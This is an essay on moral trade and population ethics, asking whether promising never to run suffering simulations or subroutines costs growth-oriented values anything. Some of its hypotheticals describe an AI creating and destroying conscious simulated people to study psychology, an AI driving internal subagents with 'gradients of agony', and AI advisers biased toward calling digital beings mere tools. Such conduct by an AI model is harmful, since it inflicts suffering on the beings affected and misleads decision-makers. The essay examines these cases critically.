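# Is a Ban on Suffering Computations a Real Concession from Growth-Oriented Values?

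## The proposed bargain, its parties, and what counts as a concession

A ban on suffering computations is one term of a proposed bargain about the long-run future. Some people want humanity or its successors to settle space and fill it with life, happiness and culture. Others care most about preventing suffering, and they fear that a civilisation spread across many stars would contain far more of it than Earth ever has. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Brian Tomasik (2011) proposed that the second group stop opposing expansion if the first group adopted stronger safeguards against future suffering. For example, the first group could agree not to spread wildlife to other worlds and not to create simulations or subroutines that suffer.

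The fairness of the offer depends on what the first group gives up. People who hope for a flourishing cosmos generally do not want anyone in it to be in pain. If they would never have run suffering computations, they give up nothing by promising not to, and the second group has made a concession in return for something it would have had anyway.

Tomasik puts the probability that space colonisation would cause more suffering than it reduces at about 70 per cent. The estimate excludes the effects of any compromise and counts only suffering, though Tomasik grants that colonisation would plausibly increase happiness too. It is a personal judgement, but he gives an argument for it. Living things on a planet capture a tiny fraction of the energy their star gives off. A civilisation that harvested the rest could run orders of magnitude more intelligent computation than biology does now, so total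 suffering would rise unless very little of that computation involved suffering. Settlers might instead rescue suffering animals on other planets, but nobody has yet found any such animals, whereas Earth has plenty of sentient life that settlers could spread.

Tomasik's reasons for not opposing expansion outright are mostly strategic. He argues that somebody will go on developing the technology, and that stopping them would take extreme measures. Those who continue will end up with most of the world's power, and they will tend to be the people who most want to expand. Opposition therefore has a tiny chance of complete success, while compromise has a better chance of getting suffering reducers an appreciable part of what they want. Compromise also leaves them better placed in the roughly 30 per cent of cases in which technological development prevents more suffering than it causes. Tomasik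 also cites Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or cheat. The best strategies in those tournaments were never the first to cheat.

Tomasik also worries about reputation. "Preventing future suffering is something that everyone cares about", he writes, and too much antagonism could erode that shared concern. He means this as a reason for civility, but it also raises a problem for the bargain, because if everyone cares about preventing suffering, the expanding side might have adopted the safeguards anyway.

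One of the two safeguards is more clearly a concession than the other. Some advocates of expansion want to carry Earth's forests and animals to sterile planets for their own sake, so giving that up would clearly be a concession. It is less clear that anybody wants suffering computations. Yet computation probably matters more to the total amount of suffering. Tomasik notes that terraforming a planet would take at least thousands of years, while digital minds should arrive much sooner and do not need terraformed planets.

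### The two families of views

Lukas Gloor, a researcher who works on risks of large-scale suffering, sorts value systems by their practical implications. A value system is downside-focused if, given the facts as they stand, it mainly implies that we should make bad things less likely. It is upside-focused if it gives great weight to bringing about very good futures, especially ones with vast numbers of flourishing beings. Gloor's downside-focused category includes people who worry mainly about inequality or violated rights. One party to this bargain holds a narrower, suffering-focused view, which gives preventing suffering priority over creating happiness or other goods. The other holds a growth-oriented view and wants a large, populous or rich future for the goods it would contain.

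Negative utilitarianism is the best-known suffering-focused view. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (s-risks are risks of suffering on a cosmic scale) describes it as giving some forms of suffering lexical priority, meaning that an act that adds no such suffering is always preferable to one that does, whatever else the second act achieves. Milder versions let happiness make up for suffering, but require many units of happiness for each unit of suffering.

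Classical utilitarianism is the standard example of a growth-oriented view. It gives happiness and suffering equal weight and seeks the greatest balance of happiness over suffering. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, explain that a classical utilitarian would consider a future with 10^20 happy lives as good as a future with 10^20 miserable lives is bad, and would therefore see an empty universe as an enormous waste. Objective list theories, on which things such as wisdom are good for a person whether or not they feel pleasant, can also support growth.

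Gloor classifies utilitarians who weigh happiness and suffering equally as upside-focused, partly for an empirical reason. The universe has more room for creating happiness than there is future suffering left to prevent, so these utilitarians will spend most of their effort on creating happiness. If the future were bleak enough, they would become downside-focused without changing any of their moral beliefs. Gloor has guessed, very roughly, that the border lies where a person counts extreme suffering as about a hundred times as important as extreme happiness. The parties therefore agree that suffering is bad, but disagree about how much good it takes to make up for it and whether any amount can.

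One of Gloor's cases shows where upside-focused and downside-focused views disagree and where they agree. In an astronomically large population, 99 per cent of individuals are very well off and 1 per cent suffer greatly. Upside-focused people may rank this future close to the best possible. People with a strongly downside-focused view would rank it much lower, closer to the disasters, because 1 per cent of an astronomical number is still astronomical. But Gloor thinks that practically every value system would favour a cure for the 1 per cent that left the rest untouched, and that only a few would favour ending the suffering by eliminating the whole population. A ban on suffering computations is meant to work like that cure, removing the suffering and leaving everything else in place.

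### Simulations and subroutines

The first of the two things the ban covers is a suffering simulation, which is a simulated world or mind in which someone suffers. Sotala and Gloor take an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An artificial intelligence that wants to learn about human psychology creates simulated people detailed enough to be conscious, puts them in various situations to see how they react, and then destroys them. If these people are conscious and some of the situations are frightening or painful, the experiment makes them suffer.

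A suffering subroutine is a suffering component of a larger working program. According to Reducing Suffering's *What Are Suffering Subroutines?*, people who use the term usually have in mind components too simple to speak up for themselves. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013) describes a more elaborate case, again involving an artificial intelligence. To make progress on string theory, the system sets up many research teams inside itself, which compete for computing power by producing good results. It could motivate the teams with pleasure, which increases a little with each discovery, or with constant discomfort, which each discovery briefly relieves. The dialogue calls these two designs "gradients of bliss" and "gradients of agony". If they do roughly the same work, choosing the kinder one sacrifices almost nothing.

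Suffering may be harder to remove from the psychology experiment than from the research teams. The owner of the string theory project needs only the physics, but an experimenter who wants to know how people behave in terror may need the subjects to feel terror, or something very like it.

Suffering subroutines could go unnoticed inside a happy world. Reducing Suffering describes a paradise of blissful simulated people whose minds contain small suffering parts, such as signals that compete for control of an action and lose. The inhabitants would never feel this suffering. Reducing Suffering concludes that if very simple processes can suffer in this way, eliminating all such suffering seems impossible without giving up computation altogether. A ban that broad would end the whole growth-oriented project, so it would clearly be a real concession. The more interesting question is whether a narrower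 ban, on computations that people can identify and do without, would also be one. Philosophers dispute whether digital systems can suffer at all, but the discussion below assumes that some can and that people can identify which.

### Moral trade, defaults and concessions

Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) gives the general theory of bargains like Tomasik's. Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. People with different moral views can both gain by trading changes in their conduct, much as people with different tastes can both gain by swapping packed lunches. In the cases that matter here, the exchange satisfies each party's moral view better than no exchange would.

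Ord's main example is a trade between two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals. Paul gives 10 per cent of his income to fight global poverty, thinks that animals do not matter morally, and eats meat mostly because it is convenient. They agree that Victoria will give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty and that Paul will become a vegetarian. Paul accepts a small inconvenience and gets several hundred dollars a year for a cause he cares about. Victoria used to give about $100 a year to such charities and would not have given 1 per cent for their sake alone, but the trade roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering, which she thinks is well worth the money.

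Trades over the cosmos could work the same way. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a society in which most people have common-sense ideals and a minority are total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of well-being. The majority takes the Milky Way, the minority takes every other reachable galaxy, and each group gets a future close to the best it can imagine. This trade works because the groups want different things. The parties seem to want the same thing on suffering computations, so a ban on them is an odd thing to trade.

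Ord judges whether a trade helps anyone by comparing it with the default, which is what a party would do, or what would happen, if no deal were made. A party has reason to accept only arrangements it ranks above the default. A concession is then a promise by a party to give up something it would have had under the default.

If Paul had already given up meat for good, on his doctor's advice, and had not told Victoria, he would keep the same promise without changing what he ate. Victoria would pay her 1 per cent, but no animal would be better off. Paul's promise would not be a concession, because he would be refraining from something he was never going to do.

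Ord calls the missing requirement counterfactual trust. Victoria must be able to trust that Paul would not have become a vegetarian anyway, and Paul needs the same assurance about her donations. This is rarely a problem with a greengrocer, who is very unlikely to have given the vegetables away for nothing. It is a bigger problem among friends, who already want to do each other good. On the subject of suffering, the two parties to Tomasik's bargain are more like friends than like a shopper and a greengrocer. Ord adds that contract law doesn't solve the problem, and that long-running deals make it worse because it becomes harder to say what somebody would have done without the deal. He expects counterfactual trust to be easiest where the promised actions take about a year, which is much shorter than a bargain over the future of the universe would last.

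A party may also be tempted to manipulate the default. Ord gives the example of a person indifferent to animals who takes up meat only so that somebody will offer him money to give it up. Similarly, a growth-oriented faction could plan suffering simulations just to have something to give up. Forethought discusses outright threats, in which one group says it will make the world worse by another group's values unless it gets its way. If plans made for leverage counted as the default, nearly any promise would look like a concession. The relevant default is what the growth-oriented side would do if it expected nothing in return for stopping.

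*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) gives another example, which helps separate how much a promise benefits its recipients from how much its makers give up. A robotics company trains its machines with a learning algorithm that works extremely well but makes them suffer. Campaigners for robot welfare want a law against it. After a long fight, the two sides agree that the company may use the algorithm only where it can show an ethics committee a clear need. This is a concession, because the company would otherwise have used the algorithm everywhere. But suppose a painless algorithm would have worked just as well and nobody at the company had looked for one. The company would then give up almost nothing by switching, and the robots would gain just as much.

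The other half of Tomasik's offer, the suffering reducers' promise to stop opposing expansion, is not an especially strong concession either. On Tomasik's own account, their opposition had only a tiny chance of success, so they give up little by dropping it, and the other side gains little beyond some goodwill. If the ban turns out to require little sacrifice from the other side, the bargain may be an exchange of two minor concessions.

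### Three answers

The first question is whether promising to run no suffering computations requires growth-oriented people to give up anything, compared with what they would do without a deal. If it doesn't, the second question is whether there is still some point in asking for the promise.

People with growth-oriented values may already endorse the ban. Sotala and Gloor observe that classical utilitarians would, all else being equal, prefer a universe of happy lives with no suffering in it. The Center on Long-Term Risk similarly notes that most moral views hold that severe suffering should be prevented but differ on what is positively good. The Center for Reducing Suffering, arguing from the suffering-focused side, says that people already agree on preventing worst-case outcomes and sees this as a reason to cooperate. It may well be, but it also suggests that Tomasik's side would be in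 Victoria's position, giving something up in exchange for abstinence that would have happened anyway.

One can object that this relies heavily on the words "all else being equal". Sotala and Gloor say in the same passage that classical utilitarians might accept astronomical numbers of suffering individuals if that were the unavoidable cost of an even larger amount of happiness, so a person can sincerely regret suffering and still plan to cause some. On this second answer, the growth-oriented default contains suffering computations wherever they produce enough of something else of value, and accepting the ban means giving up whatever those computations would have achieved beyond the best painless substitute. The losses might include worlds that people value for being real, simulations of human history, and good lives with mild suffering in them.

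The third answer is that both sides want the ban but it is still worth agreeing on, because people can fail to bring about what they endorse. In an example that Sotala and Gloor use, nearly everyone would think it an improvement if every country halved its military and spent the savings on infrastructure, but nobody has the incentive to carry this out. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes the same problem for things that many people want for moral reasons. Each person would rather contribute a share than go without, but would like it even better if the others contributed instead. Similarly, a thousand growth-oriented settlements might all deplore painful subroutines but run them anyway for fear of falling behind the rest. None of them would give up much by signing a ban that bound the others too, so it would hardly count as a concession. People who care about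 suffering would still have good reason to want it signed, though how much they should offer in exchange depends on what the settlements would have agreed among themselves.

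## The view that flourishing values already reject suffering computations

Suppose a program feels intense pain and does nothing else. It uses electricity but solves no problem, and nobody watches it or learns from it. Someone who wants a vast, flourishing future has no reason to run this program and would give up nothing by leaving it off. People who doubt that the ban is a concession can start from this case and ask whether any growth-oriented view gives a reason to run the program.

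Because a concession means giving something up, the doubters only have to show that no growth-oriented view gives a reason to cause the program's pain. They don't have to show that every such view counts the pain as bad, since someone wholly indifferent to pain would also lose nothing by accepting the ban.

### What each view implies

For a classical utilitarian, the program adds suffering and no happiness, so the world is better without it. The same is true on most views in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares populations of different sizes. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025, written partly with Fin Moorhouse) describes several of these views. On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, so a mind with a wellbeing of −10 lowers the total by 10. On a critical-level view, the value a life adds is its wellbeing minus some positive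 critical level. If that level is 5, the same mind lowers the total by 15. Variable-value views combine total and average wellbeing, and a miserable mind in a flourishing population lowers both. It would raise the average only if the existing population were even more miserable, which is not the future that people with growth-oriented values hope for.

These theories leave open what wellbeing is. MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish hedonism, on which only good and bad experiences matter, from the objective list view, which adds goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty. On a third account, preference-satisfactionism, a person's life goes well when they get what they want. The three accounts mostly lead to the same advice today, because money, education and health help people on all of them. They could lead to different advice for an advanced civilisation, which might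 fill space with "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no real autonomy and never grow. A hedonist could welcome that future, while an objective list theorist might think it had lost almost everything of value.

They don't divide in this way over useless suffering. The program has no knowledge, friends or sense of beauty, and most objective list theorists count pain as bad in itself. Perfectionists are a harder case because they value developing and exercising excellent capacities, such as reasoning or artistic skill, and a strict perfectionist might give pain no weight. Such a person would not object to the suffering in itself, but would have no reason to run the program either, because it exercises no capacity worth having.

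On a preference view, the program normally contains a strong frustrated desire, because somebody in pain wants the pain to stop. But engineers could design minds with very odd preferences. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that future beings might have all their preferences satisfied and yet have little positive experience. One can also imagine a mind that is in agony and wants to be. A strict preference theorist would have to say that this mind's life was going well. Building it would still be strange, since a mind could have equally strong and equally satisfied preferences without the agony.

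Other people value the future for its complexity, its variety or the discoveries its inhabitants would make. A program in constant pain need not be complex, and once somebody has understood it, running it again teaches them nothing. Valuing variety is harder to reconcile with the ban. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the possibility that diversity of life is morally important, in which case a universe of nearly identical, optimised lives could miss almost all the value available. Someone who took this to an extreme and wanted one of every possible kind of mind would want some miserable ones, so the ban would deprive them of something they value.

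### What else the computer could have run

Growth-oriented people have another reason to leave the program off, because they could use the computer for something better. Suppose that in an hour a machine can produce either *h* units of happiness or *s* units of suffering. For a classical utilitarian, choosing suffering is worse than choosing happiness by *h* + *s*, because it adds the suffering and forgoes the happiness. On a view where it takes *k* units of happiness to make up for one of suffering, the loss is *h* + *ks*.

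MacAskill is mainly interested in making good futures better, but in draft work he estimates that, given moral uncertainty, bads such as suffering should get roughly four to ten times the weight of goods such as happiness. If the machine could produce equal amounts of either, each unit of suffering produced instead of happiness would then lose five to eleven units of value, compared with two for a classical utilitarian.

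The lost happiness matters most to people who think achievable value grows in proportion to resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that on such a view, a future even half as good as the best feasible one must put almost all available resources to some very specific use. It seems very unlikely that this use would be pointless suffering. Someone who wanted to maximise happiness would object to every computer running the painful program, both for the suffering it causes and for the happiness it could have produced instead.

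The argument from waste has little to do with suffering as such. It also applies to an idle computer, which produces no happiness either, and misery is worse than idleness only because of the suffering itself. The argument therefore works even on a strict perfectionist, who gives pain no weight but would still rather use the computer for mathematics. It has less force for people whose values are easy to satisfy. If a small fraction of the universe's resources would achieve nearly everything they care about, they lose little by wasting the rest, though they still have no reason to use it to create suffering.

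The formula also assumes that the suffering produces nothing. If a painful process did work worth *b*, the loss would be *h* + *ks* − *b*, and a classical utilitarian would accept the pain if *b* were large enough. The argument that a ban sacrifices nothing therefore weakens as the suffering becomes more useful.

### What the two camps list as common ground

If growth-oriented people reject useless suffering this firmly, one might expect a ban on it to appear in lists of what the two camps share. Baumann (2020), in *Common ground for longtermists*, offers such a list, addressed to people who want to improve the long-run future, whether they mainly hope for flourishing or mainly fear suffering. It has four parts:

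- **Better values:** impartial altruism, and concern for all sentient beings and for future individuals.
- **Compromise instead of conflict:** avoiding destructive wars and getting better at solving coordination problems.
- **Foresight and prudence:** careful moral reflection, and precautions against the risks of powerful technologies.
- **A better political system:** in particular, one that keeps malevolent leaders and permanent totalitarian rule at bay.

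A ban on suffering computations is not among them. The closest is concern for all sentient beings, which Baumann extends to "possibly even nonbiological beings" while noting that people disagree about whether such beings will be sentient. Baumann's example of cultured meat also fits the ban well. Cultured meat would let people avoid animal suffering without changing what they eat, much as a painless algorithm would let a company spare its robots pain without losing their work.

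A later essay, *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* (Ajantaival, 2025), comes closer to endorsing the ban in principle. Ajantaival writes that people with virtually any view can agree that reducing the risk of astronomical suffering is valuable, all else being equal. He borrows a comparison with a lottery in which some tickets lead to terrible futures. Preventing extinction is like buying more tickets, which a suffering-focused person may not want to do. Reducing the number of terrible outcomes makes each ticket better, which people can welcome whether or not they want more tickets.

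Ajantaival's list of goals that people with different priorities could pursue together also omits a ban on suffering computations. The list includes widening moral concern, promoting cooperative norms around new technologies, correcting incentives to ignore harm, countering sadism and vengefulness among the powerful, and improving how institutions form their beliefs.

The omission is weak evidence that anybody would object to a ban. Both writers are looking for useful work that people could do now, and a rule about what computers may run in other star systems is poorly suited to that. Ajantaival argues that people who want to prevent astronomical suffering should generally pursue indirect goals, because long-term effects are hard to predict and people find it easier to coordinate on goals they can measure.

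But both essays come from the Center for Reducing Suffering, so they are better evidence of what suffering-focused writers think the other side would accept than of what it does accept. MacAskill and Moorhouse provide some evidence from the other side. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, with minimal suffering among animals and non-biological beings. They argue that this future might still fall far short of the best one possible, but they include minimal suffering in it without presenting that as a concession.

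### Whether suffering would be rare by default

People can sincerely oppose suffering and still let a great deal of it happen. How much suffering there would be without a ban therefore depends on what future civilisations use their computers for, as well as on what their members value. Some optimists argue that nearly all far-future computing will go to enjoyment rather than work, so suffering will be rare even without one.

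The argument starts from the expectation that most future minds will be digital, since the same resources can support many more digital minds than biological ones. Within the first few million years, those minds will have solved practically all the problems that need solving. Further space settlement will either need little computation or use programs that feel nothing. The remaining computing power will go to leisure for digital people, who will be humanity's descendants or uploads (people who have copied their minds into computers). Because they are digital themselves, they will understand digital suffering and sympathise with it. They will also want to keep working programs to a minimum, because those programs use processors that could otherwise be used for enjoyment.

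The last step is weaker than it looks, because a wish to save computing power favours efficient programs, and the most efficient program for a job might be a painful one. If a painless version needed twice as many processors, people who wanted more leisure would have a motive to use the painful version. Wanting to save computing power reduces how much work computers do without making the remaining work less painful.

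Computations run for enjoyment can also cause harm. Someone might spend a holiday in a simulated war, and the argument doesn't account for the soldiers on the other side. If they are conscious, a computation run purely for pleasure contains suffering. The designers might be able to replace the soldiers with unconscious imitations, but they would have to want to, and customers would have to accept the substitute.

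Animal farming is also a discouraging precedent for the appeal to sympathy. Humans are animals and know from experience what pain is like, yet by MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate, animal farming gives tens of billions of animals lives of misery every year. They warn that future people might treat digital beings as they now treat software, as property that owners may use as they wish. Some decision-makers might hold mistaken moral beliefs, and others might hold the right beliefs and not care. Still others might persuade themselves that digital beings are mere tools, perhaps helped by AI advisers whose training was biased towards that convenient conclusion.

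Even if the optimists are right about proportions, suffering-focused people would still want the ban, for the same reason they object to the miserable 1 per cent in Gloor's example. If only one life in a billion were miserable, a future of 10^20 lives would still contain 100 billion miserable lives.

MacAskill expects people to create bads less often than they pass up opportunities to create goods. This forecast is more cautious than the claim that suffering will almost disappear, and easier to believe. If it is right, growth-oriented people would lose little by giving up the suffering that remains, unless that suffering were unusually productive, but they might not give it up unprompted.

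### What the public says

Public opinion offers a rough check on whether ordinary people share these values. The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, has surveyed American adults since 2021 in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The latest wave with published results dates from November and December 2024, though *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that the institute ran another in 2025. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) found that 66 per cent of a nationally representative sample of 1,099 people supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 57 per cent of 1,510 people recruited through the online platform Prolific. The Prolific respondents had more experience with AI, perceived less risk from it and expressed less moral concern for it.

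The exact statement was "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs." The survey defined sentience as "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering". The percentages include everyone who agreed at least somewhat but exclude people who chose "No opinion", so the share of all respondents who agreed is lower. Pauketat and colleagues give comparable figures of 58 per cent for 2021 and 62 per cent for 2023. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* puts support in 2023 at 70 per cent. The institute collected data twice that year, which may explain the difference.

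A ban on sentient AI would forbid happy AI as well as suffering AI, so support for it is not the same as support for a ban on suffering computations. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 59 per cent of the public opposed uploading human minds to computers in 2023, and 72 per cent supported a ban on robot-human hybrids. Together, such bans would rule out most of the future that many growth-oriented people hope for, so accepting them would be an enormous concession. A classical utilitarian could oppose all of them and still gladly support a ban limited to suffering.

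The motives also seem to differ. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) reported on the first wave, of 1,232 people. It combined support for bans on sentient AI, hybrids and AI-enhanced humans into a measure of caution. Caution did not correlate with moral consideration for sentient AI, but more cautious people tended to see AI as a threat. They even tended to expect the welfare of sentient AI to matter less in the future. Support for banning sentient AI was also stronger than support for banning its use as labour without its consent. This difference is surprising if people's main worry is the welfare of such beings, though Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people may not think consent applies to AI.

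Survey questions about protecting AIs are more relevant to the proposed ban. In 2021, 75 per cent of those with an opinion agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, but only 48 per cent thought that they belong in the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests count. Respondents opposed torturing sentient AIs but showed little willingness to join a demonstration against their mistreatment. The most similar item concerned a global ban on developing "applications that put the welfare of robots/AIs at risk". That ban is broader than the proposed one, since an application can put welfare at risk without causing suffering.

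Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, raised the possibility that fear of AI might crowd out concern for its welfare. Between 2021 and 2023, people came to see AI as significantly more threatening, while support for protecting it fell by a small, statistically insignificant amount. The authors worry that sentient AIs could end up like farmed animals, which people acknowledge are sentient but don't give adequate legal protection.

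Another survey, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), found much less support for a ban. On a scale where zero is neutral, the average response to whether governments should ban AI with subjective experience was −0.13 among the public and −0.91 among AI researchers. The public was far more favourable to developers implementing safeguards now against harms and risks (1.43), and clearly rejected doing nothing (−1.36). Some of those harms may be to humans, so these responses don't directly endorse protecting digital minds, but together they fit a narrow ban on suffering better than a general ban on sentience.

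### Values that want suffering

The views so far treat suffering as bad, as neutral or, for the collector of minds, as a harm worth accepting. Retributivists think some suffering is good. They hold that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and that the world is better when they do, even if the punishment deters and reforms nobody. A retributivist could regard a computation that produces only suffering as just.

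Such values have shaped institutions before. MacAskill and Moorhouse count the brutal punishment of criminals and prisoners of war among the moral catastrophes of past societies, and argue that prevailing moral beliefs caused them, rather than a shortage of resources. If so, a civilisation won't necessarily outgrow such catastrophes by getting richer. Ajantaival counts sadistic, vengeful and retributive tendencies, among powerful agents or in society at large, as a risk factor for astronomical suffering.

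A newly created mind has done nothing wrong, so a retributivist would have no grounds for creating one in order to torment it. The demand for suffering computations would come from punishing the guilty, such as uploaded criminals. There might be few of them, but a digital prisoner could serve a million-year sentence, and the jailers could run many copies of each prisoner. Many retributivists would reject this because they believe punishment must be proportionate to the crime, but others might think some crimes deserve it.

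Someone can believe that God justly punishes the damned, even forever, as some religious traditions hold, without believing that humans should build a hell of their own, and might well think it blasphemous to try. A ban on suffering computations would not apply to divine punishment, so it would conflict only with a belief that people ought to carry out the punishment themselves.

How much these exceptions weaken the claim that "most" flourishing values reject suffering depends on whether one counts theories or people. Among theories that give people a reason to want an enormous future, the exceptions remain marginal, and retributivism by itself is no reason to settle the galaxy. The claim is less secure if one counts people, because an ordinary person can hope for a flourishing future and also want murderers to suffer in it. The AIMS survey included a question on whether it is right to protect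 sentient AIs from "vindictive or retaliatory punishment", but few people who favour a punishment would call it vindictive, so agreement would be weak evidence of how common retributive values are.

The power of retributivists may matter more than their number. A single vengeful ruler who controls many star systems could cause more suffering than billions of mild retributivists who never have the power to punish anyone. The ban would be a clear concession for such a ruler, since it would forbid something the ruler actively wants. Suffering-focused negotiators would gain more from the ruler's agreement than from a classical utilitarian's, and should expect to offer more in return.

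## The view that the ban is costly because suffering can buy other goods

Someone who isn't vengeful may still want a computation that contains suffering if it does something else they want and no painless program does it as well. In Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", a city's happiness depends on the misery of one child in a dark room. The citizens know about the child and would free it if the city could stay happy, but it can't, so most of them leave the child there.

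The citizens of Omelas count the child's suffering as bad and still accept it in exchange for everything else. A classical utilitarian would accept it too, because the city's happiness far outweighs the child's misery. In *Omelas and Space Colonization*, Tomasik recalls reacting this way in 2006, when he thought horrified readers were overlooking the joy elsewhere in the city. He now thinks that even vast amounts of happiness can't outweigh extreme suffering, and he considers space colonisation a worse trade than Omelas because he expects it to contain a far higher proportion of suffering. One might object that a spacefaring civilisation could contain no suffering, so any that occurred would be unintended, but Tomasik replies that the citizens of Omelas don't want the child to suffer either.

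Whether growth-oriented people would lose anything by promising never to accept suffering in exchange for other goods depends on how much the suffering achieves, how bad it is, and what other computations they could run instead.

### Working out the cost

Suppose a computation yields a benefit *b* and causes suffering *s*, on a common scale, and the best painless alternative yields *b′*. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering evenly values the painful computation at *b* − *s* and the painless one at *b′*. A ban forces this person to switch, which costs

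(*b* − *b′*) − *s*.

The part in brackets is the extra benefit from the pain. If that benefit is smaller than the harm of the suffering, the whole expression is negative. The person would then have chosen the painless program anyway, so they lose nothing from the ban.

Now take a suffering-focused person whose exchange rate is *w*, meaning that it takes *w* units of benefit to make up for one unit of suffering. This person values the painful computation at *b* − *ws*, and wants it stopped as long as *b* − *b′* is less than *ws*. The ban is a sacrifice for the growth-oriented side and also something the suffering-focused side wants only when

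*s* < *b* − *b′* < *ws*.

If *b* is 100, *s* is 5 and *w* is 10, the limits are 5 and 50, and the result depends on how good the painless alternative is.

| Painless alternative yields | Benefit lost by switching | What the ban costs the growth-oriented side | What the ban gives the suffering-focused side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 2 | Nothing: it switches unasked | Nothing it would not have had anyway |
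| 90 | 10 | 5 | 40 |
| 40 | 60 | 55 | A loss of 10 |

If the alternative is worth 98, the growth-oriented side drops the painful program without a ban, because it weighs benefit and suffering equally and gives up only 2 units of benefit to avoid 5 of suffering. If the alternative is worth 90, that side would keep the painful program, which it values at 95, so it loses 5 under the ban. The suffering-focused side values the same program at only 50, so it gains 40 from the switch. If the alternative is worth 40, even the suffering-focused side would rather keep the painful program, so neither side has a reason to propose a ban.

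The lower limit assumes that the growth-oriented side weighs happiness and suffering equally. If it requires *k* units of benefit for each unit of suffering, the limit rises from *s* to *ks*. MacAskill's draft estimate that bads deserve roughly four to ten times the weight of goods would put the limit between 20 and 50 in this example. The growth-oriented side would then switch to the alternative worth 90 without being asked. At ten times the weight, the two limits meet, and the ban can't be a concession. In general, the ban can be a loss for one side and a gain for the other only if they use different exchange rates between happiness and suffering, and the more those rates differ, the more such cases there are.

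At the other extreme, someone who cares nothing about suffering has a *k* of zero. For that person, every lost benefit is a net loss, including the 2 units that an even-handed person would gladly give up.

Research can also change the answer, because a better painless algorithm raises *b′*. The growth-oriented side might lose 5 by making the promise this year but nothing by making it after a few years of engineering. Someone who wants the ban could therefore fund that research instead of compensating the growth-oriented side for the promise.

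The same reasoning applies to an entire future. *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* compares a person's exchange rate, called the N-ratio, with the ratio of happiness to suffering they expect in the future, called the E-ratio. The more the E-ratio exceeds the N-ratio, the more the person will value the future and the more reason there is to prevent extinction. Suppose a future contains 100 units of happiness and 5 of suffering, a ratio of 20. Someone with an exchange rate of 10 would welcome that future, while someone with an exchange rate of 30 would rather have nothing. Both would prefer a future with 90 units of happiness and no suffering. So a person can want the ban and still welcome expansion, even if they give suffering a good deal of extra weight.

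### When nothing can make up for suffering

On a lexical view, no amount of happiness can make up for suffering, or for suffering past some threshold. The upper limit then disappears. If a computation produced 5 units of suffering and a million units of benefit, and the best alternative produced neither, a person with an exchange rate of 10 would let it run, but a person with a lexical view would want to stop it. The growth-oriented side would then lose 999,995 units, so the ban could be an enormous concession.

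The lower limit does not change. One side's lexical view does not increase what the other side gives up by making its promise, and a growth-oriented person with a painless alternative worth 98 still gives up nothing. Whether the upper limit applies depends on where the lexical threshold lies. If only torture counts as past it, someone with a lexical view might trade headaches against happiness much as everyone else does, and the upper limit applies again to any computation that causes only headaches.

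Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, presents an argument that some suffering is beyond compensation. One premise is that some lives are so terrible that a population of them is worse than any number of slightly bad lives. Another is that adding happy lives to the world, however many, makes it worse if enough lives not worth living are added with them, even if those lives are only slightly bad. The terrible lives are worse than however many slightly bad lives that takes, so they outweigh any number of happy lives too.

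A classical utilitarian would reject the premise about terrible lives, because they think enough mild misery can be as bad as any amount of agony. But many people find it hard to believe that a vast number of slightly disappointing lives could be worse than a population in torment. If they also think that enough bad lives can make any otherwise excellent world bad overall, they have a reason to want the ban even if it means giving up almost any other good.

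### Two bargains over useful pain

The sides could compromise on part of a ban. In Tomasik's example, a robotics company may use its painful algorithm only where an ethics committee sees a clear need. Tomasik compares this with disputes over animal testing, and suggests that the same arrangement could work for psychologists who experiment on conscious artificial minds.

The arrangement makes sense if painless training is nearly as good for some jobs and much worse for others. For example, the company might have two jobs, warehouse work and surgery, each causing 5 units of suffering. Switching to painless training would lose 10 units of benefit in the warehouse and 45 in surgery. If the owners count a unit of suffering as equal to a unit of benefit, a complete ban would leave them with a net loss of 5 in the warehouse and 40 in surgery. If campaigners count a unit of suffering as equal to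 10 units of benefit, they would gain 40 in the warehouse and 5 in surgery. A law that exempted surgery would give the campaigners 40 of the 45 units they could gain, and the company would lose 5 of the 45 it could lose.

These owners are unusually conscientious. A company that looked only at its profits would lose the full 10 and 45, and might fight the ban harder. It would also have a reason to exaggerate its needs to the ethics committee, because the committee can't easily tell how well a painless algorithm would work if nobody has tried to build one.

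Tomasik's other example treats suffering subroutines as a kind of pollution. Many factions want to run learning programs that contain them, and negative utilitarians want to prevent this. Tomasik borrows a solution from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that if bargaining is cheap and everyone's rights are clear, a polluter and the people it harms can agree to stop any pollution that does more harm than good. Negative utilitarians could offer the other factions stars and planets that they might otherwise have controlled themselves, in exchange for using slightly less efficient algorithms that don't suffer.

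Stars are a sensible thing to trade because the two sides value them so differently. Tomasik points out that negative utilitarians want some computing power to work out how to reduce suffering, but don't want to fill the cosmos with anything in particular. They might lose little by giving up a distant galaxy, while a faction that wants as many happy minds as possible could use every star in it.

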